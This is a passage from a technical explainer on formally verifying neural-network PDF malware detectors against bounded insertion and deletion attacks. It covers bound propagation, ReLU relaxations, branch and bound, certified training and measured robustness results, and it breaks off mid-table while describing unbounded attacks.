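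Deletion has the opposite side effect. When Chen and colleagues delete a subtree, they keep any object that another part of the file also refers to. If the shortest path to that object ran through the deleted subtree, the extractor now finds the object by another path, which can raise features elsewhere from 0 to 1. The deletion boxes for A and C fix those features at 0.

Ordinary files also contain shared objects of this kind. The benign paths that Šrndić and Laskov list include /OpenAction/Contents and /OpenAction/D/Resources/ProcSet. /Contents and /Resources normally belong to a page, and many documents use /OpenAction to jump to a page when they open. The extractor evidently reached the page through the action before reaching it through /Pages. In a one-page document, deleting the action would make the page's paths start with /Root/Pages instead. In a longer document, deleting it might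 not change any features under /Root/Pages, because the features are binary and the other pages may already supply the same paths.

One could fix the definitions by measuring subtree distance on the tree that the extractor produces. The added /Metadata entry would then be an edit of distance two, an insertion in one subtree and a deletion in another, and none of the five properties would cover it. The proofs are correct either way because they are about vectors. But "insertion within one subtree" would then cover fewer edits than it seems to, and would exclude the /Metadata edit, which takes only one line.

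How much this matters in practice is an open question, but it would be fairly easy to study. One could add such references to the test files, extract the features again, and count how many vectors leave their boxes and how many labels change. Widening the boxes to include these vectors would make them much larger. A new reference can point to almost any object in the file, so many present features would have to be allowed to decrease as well as increase, even for property B.

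Changing the extractor looks more promising. It could explore each subtree under the root with a separate record of visited objects, so that a reference in one subtree could not remove paths from another. However, the list of features would be longer and more repetitive. Every page has a /Parent entry that leads back to the page tree, so any subtree with a reference to one page could include the paths of the whole document.

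## How a verifier proves a region safe

A verifier takes one box at a time, together with the network's weights, and tries to show that the network labels every vector in the box malicious. The label is malicious when s, the malicious score minus the benign score, is above 0. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) turns the task into a search for the minimum of s. If the lowest value of s in the box is positive, the claim is true; otherwise, the vector that produces that value is a counterexample.

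To prove a region safe, a verifier can find a positive lower bound on s, meaning a number that s provably never falls below in that region. The exact minimum isn't necessary, and finding it often takes a lot of computation.

The toy file from the previous section is small enough to work through by hand. Its vector is (1, 0, 0), for a script and no metadata, and insertion under /Root/Metadata gives the box x₁ = 1, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x₃ ≤ 1. Suppose the detector is this made-up network with three hidden units:

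h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4x₃)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.6x₂)
h₃ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − x₁)
s = h₁ + h₂ + 1.2h₃ − 2.5

### Plain intervals

The simplest method works out a lowest and a highest value for every quantity in the network, starting from the inputs and moving forward one layer at a time. Take a weighted sum z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b in which each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. Its lowest value uses lᵢ wherever the weight is positive and uᵢ wherever the weight is negative:

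lowest z = b + (sum of wᵢlᵢ over positive wᵢ) + (sum of wᵢuᵢ over negative wᵢ)

The highest value uses the opposite ends. ReLU never falls when its input rises, so it turns a range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. On the toy box this gives:

| Unit | Range before ReLU | Range after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | [0.6, 2] | [0.6, 2] |
| h₂ | [1, 1.6] | [1, 1.6] |
| h₃ | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] |

The score is therefore at least 0.6 + 1 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.9 and at most 2 + 1.6 + 1.2 − 2.5 = 2.3. This range includes negative values, so these bounds do not prove the region safe.

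No vector in the box scores −0.9, because the first unit reaches its minimum of 0.6 only if x₂ and x₃ are both 1, while the second reaches its minimum of 1 only if x₂ is 0. Plain intervals ignore that the units share inputs. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, call this the dependency problem and give a simpler example. If x lies between 0 and 1, so does 2x − x, but interval arithmetic treats 2x and x as unrelated and gives [−1, 2].

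Such bounds can be loose, but they always contain the network's true outputs. Wang and colleagues prove this from two facts. If every input range shrinks to a single value, the calculation gives exactly the network's output, and widening the input ranges can only widen the output range. So the range for a whole box must contain the output for every vector in it. Chen and colleagues use this property to define a sound analysis, one whose computed set of outputs includes every output the network can produce on the region.

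### Formulas that keep track of shared inputs

Symbolic interval analysis reduces the dependency problem by carrying formulas forward as well as numbers. The inputs of h₁ and h₂ are positive throughout the toy box, so ReLU leaves them unchanged:

h₁ = 2 − x₂ − 0.4x₃
h₂ = 1 + 0.6x₂

Adding the two formulas cancels most of the effect of x₂, which plain intervals could not do. With t = x₂ + x₃, which runs from 0 to 2, the score becomes

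s = 0.5 − 0.4t + 1.2h₃, where h₃ = ReLU(t − 1).

h₃ is difficult because its input, t − 1, runs from −1 to 1, so no single linear formula describes it over the whole box.

ReluVal, the verifier that Wang and colleagues built on this method, replaces the formula for such a unit with numerical bounds. Since h₃ is at least 0, s is at least 0.5 − 0.4t, which is −0.3 when t is 2. This bound is much better than −0.9 but still negative.

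In a network with several layers, such as the PDF detector with its two hidden layers, the verifier computes a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value, both written as formulas in the original features. To get the lower bound for a unit in the next layer, it combines the lower bounds of the units that feed in with positive weights and the upper bounds of those with negative weights. Each ReLU whose input can be either negative or positive within the region makes the bounds somewhat looser, and later layers can amplify that looseness.

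### Relaxing a ReLU that crosses zero

The same group's next verifier, Neurify, keeps a formula even for a unit like h₃. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, enclose the bent graph of ReLU between two parallel straight lines. If the input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

(u / (u − l)) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (u / (u − l)) · (z − l).

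Replacing a ReLU with simpler limits in this way is called a linear relaxation. Chen and colleagues use one to handle the ReLUs when they verify their PDF detector.

For h₃, l is −1 and u is 1, so both lines have a slope of ½ and the limits are 0.5(t − 1) ≤ h₃ ≤ 0.5t. Putting the lower line into the score gives

s ≥ 0.5 − 0.4t + 0.6(t − 1) = −0.1 + 0.2t.

This is lowest at t = 0, where it is −0.1, so the bound has improved again but still doesn't prove the region safe. The minimum occurs at the vector (1, 0, 0), the original file, which the network labels malicious with a score of 0.5. There the lower line allows h₃ to be −0.5, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number, so ReluVal's cruder limit of 0 is tighter here. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey of these methods, notes that the range Neurify computes for a unit need not lie inside ReluVal's.

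Neurify's lines have the smallest possible maximum distance from the ReLU graph, but this doesn't always give the best bound on the score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, describe verifiers that can use any lower line αz with α between 0 and 1, and adjust α for each unit to raise the final bound. On the toy network, the lower line then gives

s ≥ 0.5 − 1.2α + (1.2α − 0.4)t.

With α = 1/3, the term in t vanishes and the bound is 0.1, which proves the box safe. With α = 0 the bound is −0.3, as in ReluVal, and with α = 1 it is −0.7. All of these bounds are valid, so a verifier can try many slopes and keep the best result.

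A verifier can also combine both lower limits, ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z, with Neurify's upper line. The three limits form a triangle around the graph of ReLU. A linear programming solver, which finds the minimum of a linear formula under linear constraints, can then compute the bound. This also gives 0.1 on the toy network, but it is slower on large networks, so many verifiers push a single pair of lines through the layers instead.

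### Splitting into cases

Better lines don't always suffice, particularly when many units cross zero. The verifier can then split the problem in two at one of those units. In the toy network, h₃ is 0 when t is at most 1 and equals t − 1 when t is at least 1, so each half has an exact formula:

| Half of the box | h₃ | Score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 | 0 | 0.5 − 0.4t | 0.1, at t = 1 |
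| 1 ≤ t ≤ 2 | t − 1 | 0.8t − 0.7 | 0.1, at t = 1 |

The halves cover the whole box, and the score is at least 0.1 in both, so the network labels every vector in the box malicious. The four corners, which are the only vectors that a file can have, agree with this:

| Vector | Metadata added | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | None | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1, 0) | Type | 1 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
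| (1, 0, 1) | Length | 1.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | Both | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.9 |

If an attacker adds one metadata entry, the file moves close to the boundary, but adding the other makes it look more malicious.

The general procedure is called branch and bound:

1. Compute a lower bound on s for the current part of the box. If it is positive, that part is finished.
2. If it is not, run the real network on one or more vectors from that part. If any of them has a score of 0 or less, stop and report a counterexample.
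3. Otherwise choose a ReLU that still crosses zero, split the part into the half where its input is negative and the half where it is positive, and return to step 1 for each half.
4. When every part has a positive lower bound, the whole box is safe.

The choice in step 3 doesn't affect correctness, but it can greatly affect the running time. Neurify starts with the units whose inputs have the most influence on the output.

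The verifier must also keep the condition that defines each half. If it sets h₃ to 0 without requiring t to be at most 1, t = 2 is still allowed and the result is −0.3 again. If it sets h₃ to t − 1 without requiring t to be at least 1, the result is −0.7. A linear programming solver handles such conditions easily, but the faster methods that only pass linear bounds through the network originally could not include them.

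Beta-CROWN solves this by adding a multiple of the condition to the score. In the first half, t − 1 is never positive, so adding β(t − 1) with β ≥ 0 can only lower the formula:

s ≥ 0.5 − 0.4t + β(t − 1).

With β = 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.1 for every t, including those outside the half, so the verifier can minimise over the full box and still get the correct bound. In the second half, subtracting 0.8(t − 1) has the same effect. Wang and colleagues choose these multipliers automatically. They report that their verifier is up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programming.

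ReluVal splits the inputs instead, cutting the range of one feature in half and bounding each piece separately. With small enough pieces, the bounds get arbitrarily close to the true range. But halving each of the 1,195 features under /Root/Pages once would produce 2¹¹⁹⁵ pieces. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes input splitting as inefficient when there are many inputs and cites evidence that splitting on ReLUs works far better.

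Software analysis also computes ranges of possible values. Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese (2022), in *Certifying Machine Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis*, rewrite a model and its attacker as one ordinary program and compute ranges for its variables. At an if-statement, their analysis can follow the two branches separately, which is more precise than merging them into a single range. The attacker can be any program, so the set of edits does not have to be a box.

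### Proved, counterexample or unknown

A verifier can prove the box safe, find a vector in the box that the network labels benign, or stop with the result unknown. On the toy network, plain intervals, ReluVal's rule and Neurify's lines all left the result unknown, even though the box was safe. An unknown result lowers verified robust accuracy as much as a counterexample does.

Counterexamples are easy to check, because anyone can run the network on the vector and look at the label. A relaxation often suggests false ones, as it did with the original file above, so Neurify runs the real network on each candidate before reporting it. Similarly, when two tools disagree in the yearly verification competition, the one that claims a violation has to produce a vector that really causes it (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP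 2025)*). A tool earns 10 points for correctly reporting either safety or a violation, earns none for an unknown or a timeout, and loses 150 for a wrong answer, because a false proof is much worse than no proof.

A verification method is sound if it never gives a false proof, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. Interval bounds and fixed relaxations are sound but incomplete. Branch and bound is both sound and complete if it can keep splitting until no ReLU's input range crosses zero and then solve the remaining linear problem exactly.

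Completeness helps little if the verifier runs out of time. In 2018, Wang and colleagues tested Neurify on an Android malware detector with two hidden layers of 200 units, the same hidden layers as the PDF detector. They gave it an hour for each of 500 questions about whether adding permissions to a malicious app could make it look benign, and it ran out of time on 176. It timed out on none of the 100 questions with the smallest regions and on 74 of the 100 with the largest. The paper's tables give different counts of proofs and counterexamples among the other 324 answers.

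A proof that is sound in exact arithmetic can fail on a computer, which rounds most fractions. A tiny rounding error in an early layer can grow when later layers multiply it by large weights. ReluVal and Neurify round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range still contains the true one. Wang and colleagues found that some counterexamples reported by an earlier tool, Reluplex, were false because of rounding. Missing a real counterexample would be more serious, since the verifier could then certify a box that contains a benign-looking vector.

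### Integer programming, SMT solvers and binary features

Before these specialised methods, researchers mostly passed the problem to general-purpose solvers. Mixed-integer programming extends linear programming with variables that must be whole numbers. Bunel and colleagues give a standard way of writing a ReLU in this form, using a switch δ that must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

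If δ is 0, the third condition forces h to be 0, and if δ is 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z. The solver minimises s under these conditions for all the ReLUs at once. If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, the conditions give exactly the triangle described earlier. Solvers start with this easier problem and then split on the switches, so the method is another form of branch and bound.

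An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver looks for values that satisfy a logical combination of arithmetic conditions. Here the conditions describe a counterexample, so the box is proved safe if the solver shows that no values satisfy them. With a simple encoding, the solver could have to check up to 2ⁿ cases for n ReLUs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of them by letting the solver temporarily break the rule that links a ReLU's input to its output. The solver repairs these violations one by one and splits a ReLU into cases only if repairs keep failing. Katz and colleagues used this method to prove several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex also fits the branch-and-bound scheme, so these approaches differ mainly in how they compute bounds and choose splits. The leading tools in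 the 2025 competition included both bound-propagation methods and methods derived from SMT solving.

None of the bounds so far used the fact that path features are binary. The previous section described a score that is positive at every corner of the toy box but negative at a fractional vector inside it. A complete verifier would correctly report that vector as a counterexample to the claim that the score is positive throughout the box. More computing time would not help, because that claim is false.

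An integer program can avoid this by declaring the features to be whole numbers. It could also require x(child) ≤ x(parent), since a path cannot exist without the path above it, and so exclude many more vectors that correspond to no file. A method that works only with boxes cannot express this constraint.

Binary features also make splitting on inputs more useful. Splitting x₂ in the toy network leaves two cases, x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1. In the first, t is at most 1, and in the second it is at least 1, so h₃ no longer crosses zero and the lowest score is again 0.1. One split usually won't be enough in a network with 3,514 features and 400 ReLUs. All this extra precision requires searching more cases, while bounds on the continuous box take only a few matrix multiplications.

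### Why exact answers can take so long

The PDF detector has 400 ReLUs, so in the worst case branch and bound could face 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, a number with 121 digits. In practice, many of the ReLUs stay on or stay off throughout a given box, and good bounds eliminate large groups of combinations at once. But no known method avoids an explosion in the number of combinations for every network. Katz and colleagues showed that exact verification is as hard as some of the best-known hard problems in computer science.

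The argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. A simplified version for binary features represents true by 1 and false by 0. The expression

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

is 1 if the choice satisfies the clause and 0 if it does not. Now add up such expressions for all m clauses and let the score be m − 0.5 minus the total. If a choice satisfies every clause, the score is −0.5 and the label is benign. Any other choice scores at least 0.5. Proving that the label is always malicious therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution. A fast verifier for all networks would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and with it a huge class of other problems, known as NP, that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

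Fractional inputs complicate this argument. If every letter is 0.5, the expression above equals 1 for every clause of three letters, so even a contradictory puzzle seems to have a solution. Katz and colleagues added extra units to force the inputs close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in the proof and repaired it. They also showed that the problem remains hard with only one hidden layer and one output, but becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it is also hard to decide whether a single score from one hidden layer stays on one side of a threshold, which is the kind of question asked here.

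*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under a common assumption about how hard 3-SAT is, no method can do much better in the worst case than listing the network's linear pieces one at a time. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that adding a little random noise to the weights does not in general make the problem easy, so hard networks do not all depend on rare coincidences among their weights. In the paper's construction, rounding a fractional input to 0 or 1 never makes it a worse counterexample, so restricting the features to binary values would not make the problem easier either.

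These results concern the hardest possible networks, and Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The results explain why verifiers need time limits and why "unknown" will remain a possible answer. They are also a reason to change the network instead of the verifier, by training it so that bounds that are quick to compute are enough.

### Why the attacker's skill does not matter

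A successful proof shows that the detector labels every x′ in the region D(x) malicious. The detector's label depends only on the vector of the final file, so any file whose vector is in the region is labeled malicious, whatever the attacker knows or does. Chen and colleagues can therefore describe their guarantee as holding against the strongest possible bounded attacker.

The guarantee also holds however much computing power an attacker has. An attacker who tried every vector in a certified region would find no evasive one, because none exists. Most encryption, by contrast, is secure only because trying every key would take too long, so a fast enough computer could break it. The difficulty of exact verification does not protect an uncertified detector, because an evasive vector may be easy to find even when proving that there are none would be very hard.

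The guarantee applies only to one set of weights and one way of extracting features, so retraining the network on new malware or changing the parser requires new proofs.

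## Proofs measured on a trained PDF detector

Chen and colleagues trained their networks on PDFs from Contagio, the archive Xu and colleagues also used for their attacks. Some of the malicious files are exploits served by websites, and others are email attachments from targeted attacks.

| | Training files | Test files |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 6,896 | 3,448 |
| Benign | 6,296 | 2,698 |

The 3,514 features come from the distinct paths in the training files. The networks differ only in their training objective. Each has two hidden layers of 200 units and was trained for 20 passes through the data, in batches of 50, on one desktop computer with a single graphics card.

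### Putting the verifier into the training loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network is wrong or unsure. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a malicious file whose score is s (malicious minus benign, as before) has a loss of

L = ln(1 + e⁻ˢ),

which is close to zero when s is large and grows steadily as s falls below zero. Ordinary training adds up this loss over the files as they are. Chen and colleagues add a second term for the worst vector in the file's input region:

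total loss = L(x) + max L(x′) over all x′ in D(x).

Nobody can compute that maximum quickly, so training uses an upper bound on it. If symbolic interval analysis shows that s is at least b throughout the region, that upper bound is ln(1 + e⁻ᵇ).

The toy network from the previous section shows what the second term adds. The original file scores 0.5, so its ordinary loss is 0.474. The lowest true score in the box is 0.1, for a loss of 0.644. Neurify's lines prove only that s is at least −0.1, so training would use a loss of 0.744. The increase from 0.474 to 0.644 reflects a real weakness, and the remaining 0.1 comes from the verifier's imprecision. Training can make the network more robust by raising the lowest score, and easier to verify by changing the weights so that the bound is tighter, for example by keeping a hidden unit from crossing zero within the box.

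This may help to explain why methods that train with plain intervals currently do best on the usual benchmarks even though those bounds are loose, a result that *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) calls surprising. Training methods have also changed since the PDF study. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the more successful recent methods train with a loss that combines an attack with a verifier's bound, then use branch and bound for the final proof.

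Chen and colleagues give the two terms equal weight. They keep the ordinary term because earlier work, including *MixTrain* (2018) from some of the same researchers, found that training for robustness alone makes a network less accurate. The worst-case term applies only to malicious files. Benign files are included only in the ordinary term, and nothing else keeps the network from labelling every file malicious.

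Retraining on edited files, the older defence, uses a few examples in place of the maximum. For the retrained networks in this study, the researchers made these examples by deleting or inserting whole subtrees. Inserting a subtree sets all of its features to 1, so each insertion example is one corner of a box that may have 2¹¹⁹⁵ corners, whereas the verifier's bound covers the whole box.

To train one network for several properties, the researchers alternate between different kinds of batches. For the network called Robust A+B, some batches contain ordinary files, some contain deletion boxes and some contain insertion boxes. No single step has to satisfy every requirement, and each requirement recurs often enough that training on the others doesn't undo it.

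Training time depends largely on the number of boxes. Property B gives 288,414 boxes for the 6,867 malicious training files that the parser could read, and training for it took 102 minutes. Property E gives one box per file, and training for it took 6 minutes. Ordinary training took less than one minute.

### What the verifier proved

Robust A is the network trained with the verifier for property A, and the other Robust networks are named the same way. Adv Retrain A+B is the network retrained on both kinds of edited file. Accuracy and FPR are for unedited test files, and the last five columns give VRA. All figures except the minutes are percentages.

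| Network | Minutes | Accuracy | FPR | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | <1 | 99.95 | 0.07 | 90.25 | 0 | 49.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Adv Retrain A+B | 7 | 99.92 | 0.15 | 98.51 | 0 | 87.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust A | 11 | 99.84 | 0.33 | 99.77 | 0 | 89.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust B | 102 | 99.72 | 0.59 | 46.43 | 99.77 | 1.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust D | 104 | 98.96 | 2.30 | 18.00 | 92.21 | 9.84 | 99.91 | 99.91 |
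| Robust E | 6 | 99.14 | 1.93 | 62.68 | 91.86 | 6.12 | 99.21 | 99.21 |
| Robust A+B | 84 | 99.74 | 0.56 | 99.68 | 91.86 | 85.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Robust A+B+E | 84 | 99.15 | 1.89 | 99.03 | 99.00 | 58.58 | 88.96 | 88.99 |

The ordinary network withstands deletion within any one subtree for nine in ten files, even though it wasn't trained to, but it withstands insertion for none. This is probably because malicious files in the collection are sparse, with only four or five subtrees each, and the network has learned that sparse files tend to be malicious. Deletion makes a file sparser, while insertion makes it look more like an ordinary document.

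Training for insertion alone reverses the pattern. Robust B has property B for 99.77% of the files, but its VRA for property A is 46.43%, about half that of the ordinary network. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the training tasks. One plausible mechanism is that a network trained to ignore insertions has to base its label on the paths already in the malicious file, and deletion removes those paths. Monotonic classifiers, which guarantee robustness to insertion by design, do even worse on property A, at under 9%.

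Robustness carries over to a larger distance for deletion but not for insertion. Robust A, trained on deletion within one subtree, also reaches 89.43% for deletion within two. Robust B scores 0 on D and E. However, the distance rises from one subtree to only two for deletion, while it rises from one to 41 for insertion, so these results provide little evidence about insertion within two or three subtrees, which nobody measured here.

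Robust A+B combines the two kinds of protection at a lower FPR than any network trained with the verifier for D or E. It has property A for 99.68% of files, B for 91.86% and C for 85.28%, although its training did not include C. The paper's abstract gives the average of these three figures, 92.27%. The average over all five properties would be 55.36%, because the figures for D and E are both 0%. An average doesn't give the share of files that have all the guarantees at once. Based on the separate figures, the share with proofs of both B and C could be from 77% to 85%.

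Adding property E to the training raises D and E to about 89% and B to 99.00%, but C falls to 58.58% and the FPR more than triples.

The paper's conclusion gives the best model's results for "the insertion and deletion properties" as 99.68% and 85.28%, but both figures are for deletion, the first within one subtree and the second within two. The insertion figure is 91.86%. The paper also gives the number of malicious test files used to calculate these percentages as 3,416 in some places and 3,461 in others. The smaller number must be right, since 3,138 files out of 3,416 is 91.86% and no whole number of files out of 3,461 gives that percentage.

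A VRA of 91.86% means that 3,138 of the test files have proofs. For malware outside the test set, the figure is only an estimate, and it is reliable only if the new files resemble those in Contagio. Chen and colleagues write that with a VRA of 99%, an attacker bounded by the property cannot succeed more than 1% of the time. This is true if the attacker has to start from a randomly chosen test file, but an attacker who can choose the file would pick one of the 278 for which Robust A+B has no proof of property B.

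### Attacks on the same regions

The researchers attacked the networks inside the same regions to find out how many of the unproved files are vulnerable. For property B, their attack picks a subtree and computes which absent feature would raise the benign score most if it were present. It sets that feature to 1 and repeats until the label flips or every feature in the subtree is 1. It then tries the other subtrees, and the file counts as evaded if the attack succeeds in any of them. The attack works on feature vectors, so a success may not correspond to a working PDF.

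VRA and ERA together bracket the true robust accuracy. The table gives the bracket for each network and property, in per cent.

| Network | A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.25 to 98.51 | 0 | 49.82 to 88.44 | 0 |
| Adv Retrain A+B | 98.51 to 99.8 | 0 to 84.6 | 87.47 to 91.42 | 0 to 94.7 |
| Robust B | 46.43 to 50.06 | 99.77 to 99.97 | 1.26 to 27.61 | 0 |
| Robust A+B | 99.68 to 99.77 | 91.86 to 99.97 | 85.28 to 91.04 | 0 |
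| Robust A+B+E | 99.03 to 99.56 | 99.00 to 99.91 | 58.58 to 90.66 | 88.99 to 99.21 |

The ordinary network's zero for property B reflects a real weakness, because the attack found an evasive vector for every file. The same is true of Robust A+B on property E, where an attacker who may insert paths throughout the tree can find a vector that evades the network. Robust B's poor result on deletion also reflects a real weakness, since the attack succeeded on half the files.

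Verification proved property B for Robust A+B on 91.86% of the 3,416 files, leaving 278 unproved. The attack succeeded on only one of them, probably the one malicious file that the network misses even without edits. The other 277 may be robust, with bounds too loose to prove it, or they may have weaknesses that a greedy attack doesn't find.

Adv Retrain A+B has a very wide bracket for property B, and there are good reasons to distrust its upper end, 84.6%. The attack only adds features, so an unsuccessful attempt on a subtree ends at the corner where the whole subtree is present, which is the kind of example the network was retrained on. A network retrained on insertions alone had an ERA of only 9.57%. It is more likely that the added deletion examples changed the gradients in a way that made the attack miss evasions than that they made the network so much harder to evade by insertion.

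The network may still be robust in some places despite its VRA of 0. Each file needs 42 proofs for property B, so one difficult subtree, perhaps /Root/Pages, could disqualify every file. The bounds may also be too loose. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) describes how linear relaxations tend to be loose on networks that were not trained against them. Many networks retrained on attack examples do well under a complete verifier, but verifiers that use less compute fail to certify some of the same inputs.

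A near-zero VRA can be almost entirely due to the verifier rather than the network. In the Beta-CROWN paper, Wang and colleagues tested a network for recognising handwritten digits that had been retrained on attack examples. A fast bound proved it robust on 1.0% of 200 images. Beta-CROWN with branch and bound proved it robust on 70.5%, at about 21 seconds per image, and an attack showed that the true figure could not exceed 76.5%.

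Using several verifiers can also help, because a proof from any one of them is enough. On another digit network, Maleki and colleagues tried a fast verifier before a slow one and proved 36% of the inputs robust, compared with 22% for the slow one alone. This also cut the running time from 156 minutes to 72. The slow verifier had failed to finish on some inputs that the fast one could handle.

The same could happen with the retrained PDF network, but images are an imperfect guide because image benchmarks allow each pixel to change only slightly. In an insertion box, every absent feature of a subtree can move across its whole range, so many more hidden units are likely to cross zero. Neurify's time-outs on the largest regions of the Android detector suggest that a slower verifier might leave many boxes undecided. Chen and colleagues have released their code and models, so anyone can test this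 on the PDF network.

### A smaller region with a lower score

The VRA table understates how many files have property B for Robust E and Robust D. A file with property E must also have property B, since the box for E contains every box for B. Robust E has a VRA of 99.21% for E, so at least 99.21% of files have property B, yet the table gives 91.86%. The verifier proved E for 3,389 files but proved the weaker property B for only 3,138. Robust D has the same problem, with 99.91% for D and 92.21% for B.

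Linear relaxation can produce this result without any mistake. The lines that enclose a ReLU depend on the range of its input, and a smaller range can give lines that suit the rest of the formula less well. Take three features, all absent from the original file, with x₁ and x₂ in one subtree and x₃ in another. Let

z = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃
s = ReLU(z) − 0.5z + 0.05.

The first two terms of s add up to half the absolute value of z, so s is never below 0.05 and the label is always malicious. Now apply Neurify's lower line, which has slope u/(u − l):

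| Region | Range of z | Slope of the lower line | Lower bound on s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion anywhere | −1 to 1 | 1/2 | 0.05 |
| Insertion in the subtree with x₁ and x₂ | −0.5 to 1 | 2/3 | −0.033 |

In the larger region, the slope of ½ exactly cancels the term −0.5z, and the proof succeeds. In the smaller region, the line is steeper and the cancellation is incomplete, so the result is unknown. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) gives a simpler example, with a single ReLU, for the closely related relaxation CROWN. Plain intervals don't have this defect, because shrinking the input region can never widen them.

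The training would make such cases more common. Robust E was trained to make one bound per file positive, the one for the full box, and its loss did not reward tight bounds on the smaller boxes. Robust A+B+E, which trained on both kinds of box, reaches 99.00% on property B. For this model, the verifier proved property E for 3,040 files but the weaker property D for only 3,039, a small discrepancy that an occasional loose bound would cause. A copying or counting error could still explain the larger gaps, especially since Robust E and Robust A+B have the same 91.86% for property B.

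Property E's region contains property B's, so a proof of E also proves B. Robust E's true robust accuracy for property B is therefore at least 99.21%, from the proof of E, and at most 99.27%, from the attack. These bounds determine it to within two files, which is more precise than the table's figure. A verifier can get this improvement without any extra proofs by marking a region safe whenever it has already proved a larger region that contains it.

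### From false positive rates to false alarms

Robust training cost almost nothing in missed malware. The ordinary network, Robust A+B and Robust A+B+E all detect 99.97% of unedited malicious test files, which is all but one. The whole cost falls on benign files:

| Network | FPR | Benign test files flagged, of 2,698 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.07% | 2 |
| Robust A+B | 0.56% | 15 |
| Robust A+B+E | 1.89% | 51 |

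These counts are small enough that another sample of 2,698 benign files from the same source would, by chance, have given somewhat different numbers. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.01% to 0.27% for the ordinary network and about 0.3% to 0.9% for Robust A+B, so the difference between those two is convincing. The difference between Robust A+B (15 files) and Robust B (16 files) is too small to be meaningful.

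An FPR of 0.56% sounds harmless, and on the test set it is, because 56% of the test files are malicious. When Robust A+B raises an alarm there, it is right 99.57% of the time. This share of correct alarms is the detector's precision, and it depends heavily on how common malware is. If a fraction π of all files is malicious, and the detector catches a share R of those and wrongly flags a share F of the rest, then

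precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Suppose an email service scans a million PDFs, of which 100 are malicious and none has been edited to evade detection. Each network catches practically all 100.

| Network | False alarms | Alarms per malicious file | Precision here | Precision on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 700 | 8 | 12.5% | 99.94% |
| Robust A+B | 5,599 | 57 | 1.8% | 99.57% |
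| Robust A+B+E | 18,898 | 190 | 0.5% | 98.54% |

Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate limits an intrusion detector's usefulness more than the detection rate does. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision, but warns that precision is misleading when a test set contains too much malware, as it does here. Chen and colleagues cite the fallacy as their reason for keeping the regions small.

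The figure of 100 malicious files in a million is an assumption. In PDFrate's university test, 297 files in 100,000 were malicious, about thirty times that rate. Robust A+B would then raise 558 false alarms and 297 correct ones per 100,000 files, a precision of 35%.

The comparison changes if attackers edit their files. Suppose all 100 malicious PDFs in the million are like those in Contagio, and each attacker makes the best possible insertion within one subtree. The ordinary network could miss all of them, since the attack on its features always succeeded. The proofs imply that Robust A+B would still catch about 92, and it might catch nearly all. It would also raise some 4,900 extra false alarms. A service could probably handle these if it sent each alarm to an automatic sandbox, but probably not if people had to check them.

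## Attacks from outside the certified regions

Real attackers have no reason to stay inside a certified region. An attacker who edits three subtrees, or who both inserts and deletes, produces a file outside every region that the verifier checked for Robust A+B, so the proofs don't cover it. Chen and colleagues still hoped that the proofs would make evasion harder, and they tested this with five attacks that were not restricted to the certified regions.

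### Following the gradient without a limit

The simplest of these attacks uses the network's weights to modify feature vectors. It repeatedly makes the feature change that most favours the benign label, anywhere in the tree and in either direction, for up to 200,000 steps.

| Network | ERA after the attack | Feature changes that sufficed for every file |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 19 |
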